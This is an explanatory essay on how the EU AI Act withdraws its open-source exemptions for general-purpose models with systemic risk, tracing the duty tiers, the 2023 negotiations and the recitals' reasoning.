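# Why open-weight AI models with systemic risk get no exemption under the EU AI Act

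## What the EU asks of AI model providers and what open-source models are spared

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, requires developers of AI models to keep certain documents and take certain precautions. It exempts developers who publish a model under an open-source licence from some of the paperwork, unless the model is classed as presenting systemic risk. The law reserves this category for the most capable models and bases it mainly on the amount of computation used in training. Developers of open models in this category have the same obligations as developers of closed ones.

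The Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most of its articles deal with AI systems, meaning products that people use, such as a chatbot or a program that sorts job applications. Chapter V deals with general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of distinct tasks and which other companies build into their own products. According to the European Commission's FAQ, a model becomes part of a system once somebody adds further components, such as a user interface. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that the Act regulates models because one model can be used in many products, and the firms that make those products need to understand it to meet their own obligations. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, but the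 Commission bases its enforcement on them. The Commission alone enforces Chapter V, through its AI Office.

The duties fall on the provider, the person or body that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. The definition in Article 3 applies "whether for payment or free of charge", so a laboratory that gives its model away is still a provider. According to the European Commission, someone who fine-tunes another provider's model does not automatically take on the full set of provider duties.

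### Weights, compute and the ways of releasing a model

A trained model is a large file of numbers called weights. During training, the developer feeds the model enormous amounts of text or other data, measures how far its predictions miss, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this a very large number of times. Anyone who has the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. They can also alter it by continuing the training on a smaller set of new examples, which is called fine-tuning.

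The Act uses training compute, the total amount of arithmetic that goes into training a model, as a yardstick. It is counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs), such as one addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal points. The European Commission notes that training compute typically grows in proportion to the number of parameters (roughly, the weights) multiplied by the number of training examples. A model ten times larger that learns from ten times as much data therefore needs about a hundred times the compute.

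The Commission uses 10^23 FLOP of training compute as a rough threshold for a general-purpose model, if the model can generate language or turn text into images or video. Training a model with one billion parameters on a large amount of data takes about that much compute. The threshold for systemic risk is a hundred times higher, at 10^25 FLOP. The lower threshold is only indicative. A model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose even if its training took 10^24 FLOP, and a model below the threshold can still qualify if it is unusually versatile. The Commission concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do, but prefers it because a provider can estimate a single number fairly easily.

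Many AI companies keep a model's weights on their own servers, run the model there, and offer access through an interface. Customers send in questions and receive only the answers. The company can record what customers ask, block some requests, replace the model overnight, or close an account.

Anyone can download an open-weight model from the internet. Users run it on their own computers, where the provider cannot see what they do with it, and they can retrain it to behave differently. Publication is also irreversible in practice, because the provider cannot recall the copies.

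A free and open-source licence, as the Act defines it, must allow access, use, modification and distribution. Many open-weight models have no such licence, because their providers publish the weights but forbid, for example, some commercial uses or redistribution. The Act also requires the provider to publish information on the model's architecture and use along with the weights, and the Commission's guidelines list a lack of monetisation among the conditions. A model that fails any of these tests gets no relief, so the rules below treat it as a closed model even though anybody can download it.

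### Two tiers of duties

The lower tier covers every general-purpose model. Article 53 of the Act, in the Commission's consolidated text current to 27 July 2026, sets out four duties for providers. The provider must draw up technical documentation, including the training and testing process and evaluation results, and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request. It must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do, although it may protect its trade secrets. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting rightholders' decisions to reserve their works from text and data mining. It must also publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training, using a template from the AI Office.

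Article 54 requires providers based outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it before they place a model on the market. The representative must verify that the documentation exists and that the provider has met its obligations, keep a copy of the documentation for ten years after the model reaches the market, and answer the AI Office's reasoned requests. If the representative has reason to think that the provider is breaking the rules, it must end the mandate and tell the AI Office why.

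The open-source exemption frees providers from the two documentation duties in Article 53 and from all of Article 54. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, because a provider can release weights under even the most permissive licence and reveal very little about the data used to train them. Like all other providers, they must also cooperate with the Commission and national authorities.

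Models with systemic risk fall into the Act's upper tier. Under the Act's definition, a risk is systemic if it is tied specifically to general-purpose models' high-impact capabilities, significantly affects the EU market, and can spread at scale through the products built on those models. That impact may come from the model's reach or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Under Article 51, a model enters the tier if it has high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes when training took more than 10^25 FLOP, or if the Commission designates it as having equivalent capabilities or impact. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel.

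Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk. First, they must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do harm. Recital 114, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, particularly emphasizes doing this before the model first reaches the market. Second, they must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level from the model's development, release or use. Third, they must track serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office without undue delay. Fourth, they must protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

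The table shows which of these duties apply to whom. "Closed" here includes open-weight models whose licence or terms fail the Act's conditions.

| Duty | Ordinary closed | Ordinary open-source | Closed with systemic risk | Open-source with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art. 53(1)(a): technical documentation for authorities | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Art. 53(1)(b): information for companies building on the model | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
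| Art. 53(1)(c): copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Art. 53(1)(d): public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Art. 54: representative in the EU | If based outside the EU | No | If based outside the EU | If based outside the EU |
| Art. 55(1)(a): model evaluation and adversarial testing | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Art. 55(1)(b): assessment and mitigation of systemic risks | No | No | Yes | Yes |
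| Art. 55(1)(c): tracking and reporting of serious incidents | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Art. 55(1)(d): cybersecurity | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The last two columns are identical in every row, for two reasons. Article 55, which sets the frontier duties, has no open-source exception. Articles 53 and 54 have one, but it expressly excludes models with systemic risk. Article 53(2) reads: "This exception shall not apply to general-purpose AI models with systemic risks", and Article 54(6) has an equivalent clause. The provider of an open model therefore loses those exemptions and takes on the frontier duties at the same moment, when the model is classified as having systemic risk.

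Open providers therefore take on more new duties than closed ones when a model is classed as having systemic risk. A laboratory outside the EU that trains a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP and releases it openly on terms that satisfy the Act has two of the nine duties in the table, the copyright policy and the training summary. It would have five if it offered the model only through an interface. If its next model takes 2 × 10^25 FLOP and the presumption of systemic risk holds, the laboratory has all nine duties however it releases the model. That adds seven duties if it has been publishing openly and four if it has not.

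The number of duties that return when an open model loses the exemption is an unreliable guide to how much work they add. The provider has already published the model's architecture and instructions for use to qualify for the exemption, and it can presumably reuse much of that for the companies that build on its model. The documentation for the authorities must also cover how the provider trained and tested the model and what the evaluations found, which an open-source licence doesn't require anyone to disclose. For a small team outside the EU, finding a representative willing to vouch for its compliance may well be harder than preparing the documentation.

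The Act gives all providers the same ways to show that they comply. They may rely on the voluntary 2025 Code of Practice, whose Safety and Security chapter covers the duties for models with systemic risk. Once European harmonised standards exist, a provider that follows them will be presumed to comply with the obligations those standards cover. A provider that uses neither must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means.

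### Dates and fines

The duties in Articles 53 to 55 have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine providers for breaching them until 2 August 2026. Article 113, which sets the Act's timetable, brought Chapter V into application on the earlier date but held back Article 101, the provision on fines. The Commission's powers to demand documents, evaluate models and request corrective measures also began on the later date, because they are in Chapter IX, which followed the Act's general application date.

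Under Article 111, providers of models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Act defines placing on the market as first making a model available in the EU, so on a plain reading, new downloads of an old open-weight model do not change its deadline. A model first released in the EU in spring 2025 is therefore still in its transition period in December 2026, but one first released there in autumn 2025 had no transition period.

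The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), or Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others, but left the duties of model providers unchanged. Within Chapter V it changed only Article 56(6), on how the Commission assesses codes of practice. The compute presumption, the open-source relief and its withdrawal for models with systemic risk remain as lawmakers adopted them in 2024, as do the August 2027 deadline for older models and the rules on fines.

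Those fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under Article 101. The Commission can impose one if it finds that a provider intentionally or negligently breached its duties, withheld or falsified information, ignored a measure the Commission had requested, or refused access to a model the Commission wanted to evaluate. In setting the amount, it must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, and any commitments the provider made under a code of practice.

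The two ceilings are equal at a turnover of €500 million. A company with €10 billion in sales can be fined up to €300 million, while any provider with a turnover below €500 million can be fined up to €15 million, including a research group that earns nothing from the model it gives away. The Omnibus lowered the ceiling for mid-sized companies under Article 99, which governs fines elsewhere in the Act, by applying the lower of the two figures. Article 101 has no such rule, so a small provider of an open model depends on the Commission to keep the fine proportionate.

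## How lawmakers came to exclude the most capable open models

The Commission's proposal for the AI Act of 21 April 2021 had no rules for general-purpose models. By June 2023 both of the EU's lawmaking bodies wanted to regulate these models, and neither exempted open ones in its binding text. Negotiators added an exemption at the end of 2023, after splitting the duties into two tiers, but it covered only open models in the lower tier. The most capable open models therefore remained regulated, as all open general-purpose models would have been under the two bodies' earlier drafts.

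The European Commission proposes EU laws. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which is made up of national governments, each adopt a position on the proposal, and the three institutions then negotiate in closed meetings called trilogues. Spain held the Council's rotating presidency in the second half of 2023, so it negotiated for the governments.

### The first three drafts

The 2021 proposal dealt with AI systems. It banned some practices, set requirements for high-risk systems and demanded transparency from a few others, according to the Council of the EU's side-by-side comparison of the drafts, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (24 November 2023). Six organisations, including the code-hosting company GitHub and the model-hosting company Hugging Face, later praised the clarity of that scope in a joint paper, EleutherAI's *Supporting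 Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*. They read the proposal as placing no duties on a developer who published a model unless somebody built it into a high-risk system.

On 6 December 2022, national governments adopted a position that would have extended the law to models. The Council of the EU announced it in *General Approach on AI Act* (2022). The position created a category of "general purpose AI systems", which included pre-trained models on their own. It covered these systems however the developer supplied them, "including as open source software". Many of the requirements for high-risk systems would have applied to them, with the Commission adjusting the details later. The governments exempted scientific research and development, but made no exemption for systems released under an open licence.

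Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023, using the term "foundation models". Article 2(5e) exempted AI components under free and open-source licences, unless a provider supplied them as part of a high-risk system or another system that the Act restricted. The article's last sentence made the exemption much less useful to model developers: "This exemption shall not apply to foundation models as defined in Art 3." Article 28b then set duties for foundation models and explicitly covered those "provided under free and open source licences". When two parliamentary committees approved the text before the full vote, the think tank Open Future, which campaigns for open access to knowledge and technology, concluded in *Joint IMCO LIBE report adopted in committee* that open models would have the same obligations as all others.

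An inconsistency in the text led some developers to hope for a broader exemption. According to Recital 12b, developing open-source components together or hosting them on an open repository did not count as placing them on the market. A model that nobody had placed on the market would have no obligations under Article 28b. Open Future's *Undermining the foundation of open source AI?* called the result ambiguous. *Grassroots innovation in open models suggested amendments to the AI Act*, by the model developer Stability AI, also pointed out the conflict and noted that the reading that favored developers appeared only in the recitals, while the binding articles denied models the exemption.

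### What the open-source organisations asked for

Open Future published the joint paper on 26 July 2023 in response to Parliament's text, together with GitHub, Hugging Face, Creative Commons and two non-profit research groups, EleutherAI and LAION. Its signatories accepted that foundation models needed some rules but objected mainly to duties that a loosely organised project could not perform.

Article 28b required a quality management system, which the signatories said would need a finished product and staff who know the law. It also required developers to log the energy and other resources used in training, though open projects often train on computers that someone else runs. Developers had to keep documentation for ten years. EleutherAI had been an unincorporated volunteer group for nearly three years, and the signatories asked who in such a group would be responsible for the documentation.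 They also feared that the provision on independent experts would force projects to hire auditors, even though anyone could already inspect an open model.

The signatories proposed two sets of duties. All foundation models put into service or placed on the market would need risk assessment, data governance, technical documentation and meaningful transparency. A heavier set would apply only to models that were commercially deployed or reached "a particular threshold meriting additional scrutiny", which the future AI Office would set and periodically review. The signatories did not ask for an open-source exception to the heavier duties.

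Although this looks like early consent to the rule that lawmakers eventually adopted, another of the paper's recommendations conflicts with it. The signatories also wanted the Act to state that publishing open-source components, including models, in a public repository does not subject developers to any of its requirements. Read literally, this would have exempted a laboratory that only posted weights online, even if the model exceeded the threshold. The paper doesn't reconcile the two requests.

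The baseline is also stricter than the adopted Act, which gave smaller open developers more relief than their advocates had requested in that part of the paper. The organisations were prepared to document every open foundation model on the market and assess its risks, while the Act exempts ordinary open-source models from the documentation and does not require risk assessments for them.

### Tiers and the resistance to them

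The Commission took up a similar idea at the trilogue of 2 and 3 October. According to Open Future's *Commission proposes a “two tier compromise solution” for foundation models* (2023), it suggested good practices such as documentation and testing for all foundation models, and evaluation or outside audits for those with significant impact. One source said that size might separate the two groups. This account is third-hand, taken from a newsletter's account of reporting by the French outlet Contexte, but the Spanish Presidency soon took a similar approach in its papers. A Council of the EU note of 17 October, which has the same title as the comparison of drafts, singled out "very capable foundation models" and suggested that levies on them could help pay for the new AI Office.

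By the trilogue of 24 October, the Presidency had proposed three tiers of rules. The European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), a statement issued that day with the German developer Aleph Alpha and two other companies, described transparency requirements for all foundation models and additional requirements for very capable ones. Tech Policy Press' *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* reported that a deal along these lines seemed close after the trilogue, and that Parliament had given up its plan for uniform rules on all foundation models. The Presidency followed with a draft on 5 November.

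For a time, the Presidency wanted both stricter rules for powerful models and no special treatment for open ones. Shortly before a meeting on 14 November, Mangin reported in *AI Act, co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models* that the Presidency had proposed abolishing the exemptions for models with freely available source code.

France and Germany opposed the tiers altogether, and Italy joined them in an informal paper that month. Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) reported that the three governments wanted codes of conduct for foundation models, without sanctions at first. Under their proposal, developers would have had to publish model cards, which are short documents describing a model. In a passage quoted by TechInformed, the governments argued that "the inherent risks lie in the application of AI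 systems" and that the Act should regulate uses of AI. This would have relieved the largest models too, regardless of whether they were open or closed.

Mistral, a Paris company that publishes model weights, had an obvious interest in the outcome. *EU's AI Act could exclude open-source models from regulation* (Coulter, Mukherjee and Foo, 2023) named Mistral and Aleph Alpha as European open-source companies that had criticised earlier proposals. A longer version of the same Reuters story described the three governments' push for self-regulation as an apparent effort to support local startups. Company lobbying therefore plausibly helped shape the governments' position. The reporting does not link Mistral to the open-source clause itself, and the three governments' paper would have given the company far more than that clause did, because the paper covered models of any size and any form of release.

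In late November, Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock* reported that Parliament's negotiators would accept a code of conduct only if it came with binding basic obligations.

Outside groups also defended the upper tier. The Mozilla Foundation's *The AI Act foundation models from gridlock to go ahead* backed the strictest safeguards for the biggest and most capable models, although Mozilla makes open-source software and asked lawmakers to consider the special nature of open development. Stanford CRFM (2023), a university centre that studies foundation models, made its own two-tier proposal on 1 December and listed the Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Now Institute, the Future of Life Institute and Open Future among the groups that had argued for requirements on foundation models. The list is weak evidence that these groups opposed an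 open-source exemption, because Open Future was campaigning for open developers at the same time.

### The exemption returns with an upper limit

The exemption was still undecided in the comparison of 24 November. The Council's position had no counterpart to Parliament's Article 2(5e). The Presidency had added an alternative with the key words in square brackets, leaving open whether the exemption would cover "widely available" components or those under open-source licences. It marked the row red, for ministers and parliamentarians to settle after a political deal.

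Four days later, on 28 November, the Presidency put a more precise question to national ambassadors in another Council of the EU note with the same title. It asked whether they could accept an exemption for "open source AI models which do not pose a systemic risk". The limit on the exemption was therefore in writing ten days before the political agreement.

The draft articles attached to that note contained no open-source clause and defined a general-purpose model "regardless of the way the model is released on the market". They presumed that a model had high-impact capabilities if its training compute exceeded 10^26 FLOP, and that it had a significant impact on the market once it had 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Either presumption could put a model in the upper tier, which added three of the four duties now in Article 55, all except model evaluation. The Presidency had therefore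 drafted the upper tier for both open and closed models before it asked governments whether open models below that tier could be exempt.

The question followed a pattern that Parliament had already used, which was to exempt open-source products unless they fell into the category that the Act treated as dangerous. In the same sentence, the Presidency asked about exempting open-source AI systems "which are not high risk", and Parliament's Article 2(5e) had likewise left high-risk systems out of its exemption. The request is unattributed in the note, but Parliament may well have been its source, because the Council had no such exemption of its own and the Presidency paired the question with one on measuring energy consumption, another subject from Parliament's text.

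The tiers made this bargain possible because they let negotiators treat the most capable open models differently from volunteer projects. Under Parliament's single list of duties, exempting open models would have freed both groups, while refusing the exemption would have required volunteers to have quality management systems and auditors. But the tiers don't fully explain the bargain, since the Presidency had proposed them in early November while trying to abolish the exemptions. In the weeks between that proposal and the bargain, three of the largest member states rejected binding rules for foundation models, and the Presidency held a series of technical meetings with Parliament. The exemption for smaller open models can be read as a modest concession to governments worried about their startups, which kept the upper tier that Parliament wanted. The dates fit this reading, but it remains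 an inference.

Negotiators changed the draft again during the final trilogue, which began on 6 December and ran through the night. On 7 December, Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) relayed Euractiv's account of a compromise document. The compute threshold had fallen to 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the earlier figure, and the number of business users had become one of several criteria the AI Office would use to designate models. The Act would not apply to open-source models with public parameters, except for the copyright policy, the training summary, the obligations for systemic models and some responsibilities towards other companies in the supply chain. The same day, Reuters reported on a leaked proposal under a headline about excluding open-source models from regulation. Coulter and colleagues mentioned high-risk and banned uses as exceptions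 but not systemic risk, so readers could easily have thought the exemption was much wider than it was.

Open developers gained the exemption just as the lower threshold reduced the number of models that could use it. The November draft required every provider to evaluate its model, but the December compromise kept that duty only for models with systemic risk. This left mostly documentation duties in the lower tier, so exempting open models from that tier was much less risky.

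### From the December deal to the adopted law

Parliament, the Council and the Commission reached political agreement on 8 December 2023. Open Future published the compromise clause six days later in *A Frankenstein-like approach* (2023). The clause began "This Regulation shall not apply to AI models" and covered models under a free and open-source licence with public weights, architecture and usage information. These models would still need a copyright policy and a training summary, and would still be subject to all of Article D, which contained the duties for models with systemic risk.

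Taken literally, that wording would have subjected open models with systemic risk to the frontier duties but exempted them from the two documentation duties. Open Future nevertheless read it as giving documentation relief only to models below the threshold. The November draft supports that reading, since its Article D applied "in addition to" the general obligations. In the adopted Regulation, lawmakers replaced the broad exclusion with the narrower exceptions in Articles 53(2) and 54(6), neither of which covers models with systemic risk.

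The sharpest criticism of the deal from the open-source side concerned the relief for smaller models. Open Future found the tiers very similar to those in the July joint paper, but argued that documentation is good practice for any well-run open project and fairly easy for one that already meets the exemption's conditions. It said that waiving this requirement allowed open models to be less well documented than closed ones and gave companies a reason to adopt an open licence just to avoid paperwork. It proposed dropping the exemption for models, keeping one for open-source AI systems and relying on the tiers. The most capable open models would still have had the full set of duties under this proposal.

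In *On openness copyright EU AI Act final version appears to include promising* (2023), Creative Commons called the Act's compute threshold for systemic risk arbitrary but welcomed the AI Office's apparent power to update it. It hoped the final rules would distinguish developers of pre-trained models from third parties who fine-tune them. In *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results* (2023), the legal scholar Hacker called the agreement as a whole extremely important but listed its treatment of open source among the aspects that deserved criticism.

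### Reasons that lawmakers gave and reasons that others supplied

Lawmakers documented their changes better than their reasons. The Presidency put its question of 28 November to the ambassadors without arguing for the exemption or for its limit. It did explain the upper tier. The draft definition referred to highly capable models whose outputs "may not be known and understood" when the developer releases them, a concern that applies equally to open and closed models. In the note, the Presidency also proposed letting the Commission ask providers to withdraw or recall a model, but it made no provision for weights that people had already downloaded. The note contains no record that the negotiators discussed the fact that nobody can take back an open release.

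The official reasons are in the adopted preamble. Recital 104 says that transparency and an open licence are not enough to exempt a model with systemic risk, and recital 112 says that compliance measures may be harder to apply after an open release. Recitals carry weight as the lawmakers' agreed explanation, but they don't show which argument persuaded a particular government or parliamentary group in December 2023.

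Commentators suggested their own reasons for the exclusion. Open Future wrote that advanced models often have backers who can handle heavier compliance demands, an argument close to the one the open-source organisations had made in July. It also inferred from the conditions on public weights and architecture that the drafters wanted to deter "open washing", in which a company calls a model open without sharing what others need to study it. Tech Policy Press observed that stricter duties for the most powerful models would fall mainly on non-European companies. These are outside interpretations of the compromise, though each of these considerations may have influenced the negotiators.

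In a discussion on the Open Source Initiative's forum, *Ensuring Open Source AI thrives under the EU's new AI rules*, a staff member who had previously worked for the EU claimed to have been responsible for creating the Act's exemption for open-source AI, and recalled that nobody at the time knew what open-source AI meant. This is one person's recollection, and it concerns the exemption rather than the origin of its upper limit, which matters more here. The negotiating notes do not record who proposed that limit, and neither they nor the press reports give a reason for lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP.

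### The 2026 amendments

The Digital Omnibus left Articles 51 to 55 as lawmakers had adopted them in 2024, so it did not extend the open-source relief to models with systemic risk. Its final text doesn't include failed amendments, so we can't tell from it whether anyone sought an extension in 2026. In the 2023 negotiations, the closest thing to such a proposal was a request from open-source organisations to keep publication in public repositories outside the Act. Their request had no size limit, but they also called for heavier duties above a threshold.

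## The argument that openness supplies information but not safety

Lawmakers gave their reasons for treating open-source models differently in recitals 102 to 104 of the Act. They did not present them as a single argument, but together with Article 55 the recitals support this reconstruction:

1. Providers of open-source models get relief from documentation duties because publication already gives the public much of the information those duties demand.
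2. The frontier duties in Article 55 demand something else, namely testing, risk mitigation, incident reporting and cybersecurity.
3. Publishing a model's weights does none of that work.
4. Openness is therefore no reason to waive the frontier duties.

Premise 1 comes from recital 102, which gives two reasons for favoring open models (ai-act-law.eu, *Recital 102 Transparency obligations for general-purpose AI models under open-source license*). They can contribute to research, innovation and economic growth, and they "ensure high levels of transparency and openness" if the provider publishes the weights and information on architecture and use. Recital 103 limits the open-source exemption to models that the provider does not monetise. Recital 104 limits it to transparency duties and withholds it from models with systemic risk.

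Recitals are not binding. Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024), a law firm's note, describes recital 102 as indicating what the legislators intended. The recitals can therefore help a court or the Commission interpret Articles 53 to 55, but a provider cannot rely on them to escape a duty those articles clearly impose.

### What "a sufficient reason" means

The conclusion in step 4 is stronger than what lawmakers wrote. Under *Recital 104*, the transparency and open license of a model with systemic risk are not "a sufficient reason to exclude compliance with the obligations under this Regulation". This wording leaves room for openness to count in favor of an exemption, even though it isn't enough on its own.

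Read literally, the recital rejects only the inference that a model should be exempt because it is open. It is compatible with the view that openness makes some models safer, or even most of them. Proving that open release lowers risk on average would not refute it, because a critic would also need to show that openness makes the frontier duties useless. Supporters of the exclusion also can't cite the recital as a finding that open models are more dangerous than closed ones.

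The European Commission seems to accept this weaker reading. In its Q&A, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, it acknowledged that publishing advanced models may bring significant benefits to society, including more AI safety research, but added that people can more easily circumvent or remove the safeguards of such models.

The articles are stricter than the recital. Under the recital, openness is insufficient by itself, so it might be enough when combined with something else, such as an excellent public record of safety tests. Article 53(2) allows no such combination. A provider may try to persuade the Commission that its model does not present systemic risk, but once the model is in that category, the provider cannot regain the documentation relief through openness.

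The weaker wording could matter in deciding how much Article 55 requires. Providers must mitigate risks and ensure an "adequate" level of cybersecurity, and what is adequate depends on the circumstances. Under the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), signatories should choose safety measures that suit how they release and distribute the model. The Code lists both a lack of transparency and vulnerability to the removal of guardrails among the possible sources of systemic risk. An open provider can plausibly claim credit on transparency, but will usually have to admit to a larger problem with guardrails.

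### How much the information premise explains

Information cannot be the only reason for the open-source exemption. Suppose two laboratories publish equally capable models with the same information about architecture and use, but one chooses a permissive licence and the other forbids commercial use. Only the first gets the exemption. The European Commission also denies it to a provider that allows free academic use but charges companies, however much that provider publishes. Lawmakers wanted to reward developers who let others build on their work, which is the other reason in recital 102.

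*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), a study of how companies might get around the Act, describes the exemption as an implicit exchange. It warns that companies can take the regulatory benefit and give little in return, by withholding parts of the technology or its documentation or by using restrictive licences. It attributes this to the Act's lack of a definition of free and open-source licences. CNIL, the French data protection authority, had also noted in *In depth analysis open source practices in artificial intelligence* (2024) that the Act does not define open-source AI and only describes certain licences in recital 102.

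The Commission's July 2025 guidelines have since closed much of that gap. They give examples of licence terms that disqualify a model and require the published information on use to cover at least the model's inputs and outputs, its capabilities and limitations, and the technical means needed to integrate it into other products. They still allow a provider to verify users for security reasons and to add proportionate restrictions on uses that would seriously endanger public safety or fundamental rights.

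Even so, a provider can get the exemption while withholding much of what the documentation for authorities would contain. According to the European Commission, this includes information on the testing and validation data, computing resources and energy consumption. Premise 1 is accurate only if "much of the information" means the information people need to use the model.

The rest of recital 104 is better evidence for the reconstruction. Lawmakers kept the copyright policy and the training summary even for small open models because an open release "does not necessarily reveal substantial information" about the training data or copyright compliance. The argument about the frontier duties follows the same logic, in which a duty is lifted only where publication already achieves its purpose. This suggests that lawmakers compared openness with particular duties and did not simply regard open developers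 as more trustworthy.

Lawmakers did not apply this reasoning entirely consistently. A developer that publishes its whole training set must still complete the AI Office's template, although anyone could inspect the data. Yet a developer of an ordinary open-source model need not document its test results for the authorities. Weights reveal no more about past tests than about copyright, so if information had been the only consideration, lawmakers would have kept that duty too. A wish to spare open developers paperwork better explains why they dropped it.

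### Why the documentation duties return

Publishing a model reveals as much about it whether it was trained with 5 × 10^24 or 2 × 10^25 FLOP. On premise 1 alone, the larger model should therefore keep its documentation relief while taking on the frontier duties. Read literally, the December 2023 compromise text would have done this, but the adopted Act imposes the duties and also withdraws the relief.

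The guidelines barely explain why models with systemic risk lose the open-source exemption. After giving the reasons for the exemption, the Commission adds only that an open licence is not sufficient to exempt a model with systemic risk from "these obligations", meaning the documentation duties and the duty to appoint a representative. The distinction between information and safety is least helpful for these duties, since documentation is information.

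A better explanation is that the missing information matters more when a model could cause large-scale harm. The AI Office can hardly judge whether a provider tested such a model properly without a record of its training and testing. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* supports this explanation, because it bases one set of documentation commitments on both Article 53(1)(a) and Article 55(1). Signatories must document the model's architecture, evaluations and safety measures in detail for the AI Office, and keep these records for at least ten years after the model reaches the market. On this view, open-weight models with systemic risk lose the exemption from technical documentation because the Commission needs that documentation to supervise the duties specific to such models. The recitals do not give this reason, so it is an inference.

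The argument works less well for the information owed to companies that build on the model. An open provider has already published most of it, so the duty adds little beyond the type, origin and selection of the data. Publishing a model does not provide a representative in the EU, so Premise 1 does not explain why lawmakers waived the duty to appoint one for small open models or why they restored it for large ones, though the AI Office would understandably want a contact in the EU for a model with systemic risk.

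*What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025), a guide published on Hugging Face, describes the waived duties as "redundant or impractical" for openly shared models. Redundancy is the reason in premise 1. Impracticality is a separate reason, and it would also support relaxing some of the frontier duties, since a provider can't observe what others do with downloaded weights. Lawmakers drew nearly the opposite conclusion in recital 112. The Commission says that because compliance may be harder after an open release, providers may need to assess and mitigate the risks beforehand.

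### Whether outside scrutiny can replace the provider's own tests

Premise 2 is close to the text of Article 55, although the contrast between information and safety is slightly overstated, since providers must also produce information by documenting their adversarial tests and reporting incidents. But Article 55 also requires a provider to find out what harm its model could do and act on what it finds, and a provider can publish its weights without learning anything new about the model.

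Open-source advocates' strongest objection is to premise 3, that publishing weights does none of this work. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), public weights let outsiders inspect and evaluate a model and identify vulnerabilities in ways that closed release does not allow, which makes transparency a form of governance. The framework cites scholars who argue that developers find and fix bias and security flaws sooner in open models, that evaluations become more credible when many people can review them, and that open code gives auditors evidence they can verify. On this view, it is hard to see what the provider's own tests add if hundreds of independent researchers test the model.

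The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* partly supports the point. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model after it reaches the market, and publishing the weights is one accepted way to do so. Its examples of suitable monitoring include community-driven evaluations, public leaderboards and support for academic research. Premise 3 is therefore false if taken literally, because publication can provide part of the monitoring that the Code attaches to the frontier duties. A more defensible version is that publication doesn't do enough to replace the provider's duties.

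The main reason is that the public can test the weights only after release, but under the Code a signatory must complete a full assessment before it places the model on the market. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also gives priority to testing for worst-case misuse before release, including deliberate retraining for harm. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* emphasizes public scrutiny but treats it as an addition to earlier checks, recommending full access for auditors before release and a staged release to progressively larger groups.

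Outside researchers also choose what to study. They may examine a popular model thoroughly and ignore an equally capable one, or test for bias and never look at biological weapons. Nobody has to fund the work or report the results to the AI Office. Someone who downloads a model also usually has less to work with than an evaluator under the Code, who should receive relevant training data, past test results, an adequate computing budget and enough time. The Code gives 20 business days as suitable for most cases.

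Some leading open-weight developers seem to have left safety testing to others. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) reviewed what such developers had disclosed and found no indication that they ran rigorous safety evaluations. DeepSeek, the Chinese laboratory, had reported none for its R1 model. This evidence dates from July 2025, before the frontier duties applied, and companies may have run tests they did not disclose. The toolkit also supports the advocates' point that outsiders can do valuable tests, since its makers used their access to the weights to examine how well safeguards survive modification.

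### An open model under Article 55

A hypothetical laboratory has trained a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and accepts that the model presents systemic risk. It releases the model under a permissive licence and publishes the weights, the architecture, instructions for use and a long technical report on training and testing. It relies on the Code to show compliance. Article 55(1), as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, has four points, and publication affects each differently.

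Point (a) requires model evaluation, including documented adversarial testing. The technical report may satisfy much of the documentation requirement if the laboratory ran suitable tests. The Code requires those tests to match what relevant misusers could do, which for an open model surely includes fine-tuning it to remove its safeguards. The laboratory must also bring in qualified independent evaluators before release, unless it cannot find any despite an early search or the model is no riskier than one already assessed. Publishing the weights gives later evaluators the released version, but they are also entitled to the version with the fewest safety measures, which the laboratory may well have kept private.

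Under point (b), the laboratory must assess and mitigate systemic risks. The Code lists four that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each, the laboratory must estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable, and proceed only if the model stays within it. Publishing the weights does not help with that decision, and it rules out some safeguards, such as filtering requests, which the laboratory cannot do on other people's computers. The laboratory can still remove dangerous material from the training data, which the *2026 Singapore Consensus* describes as currently the hardest safeguard to strip out after release. The Code gives withholding the weights at first as an example of a safety measure.

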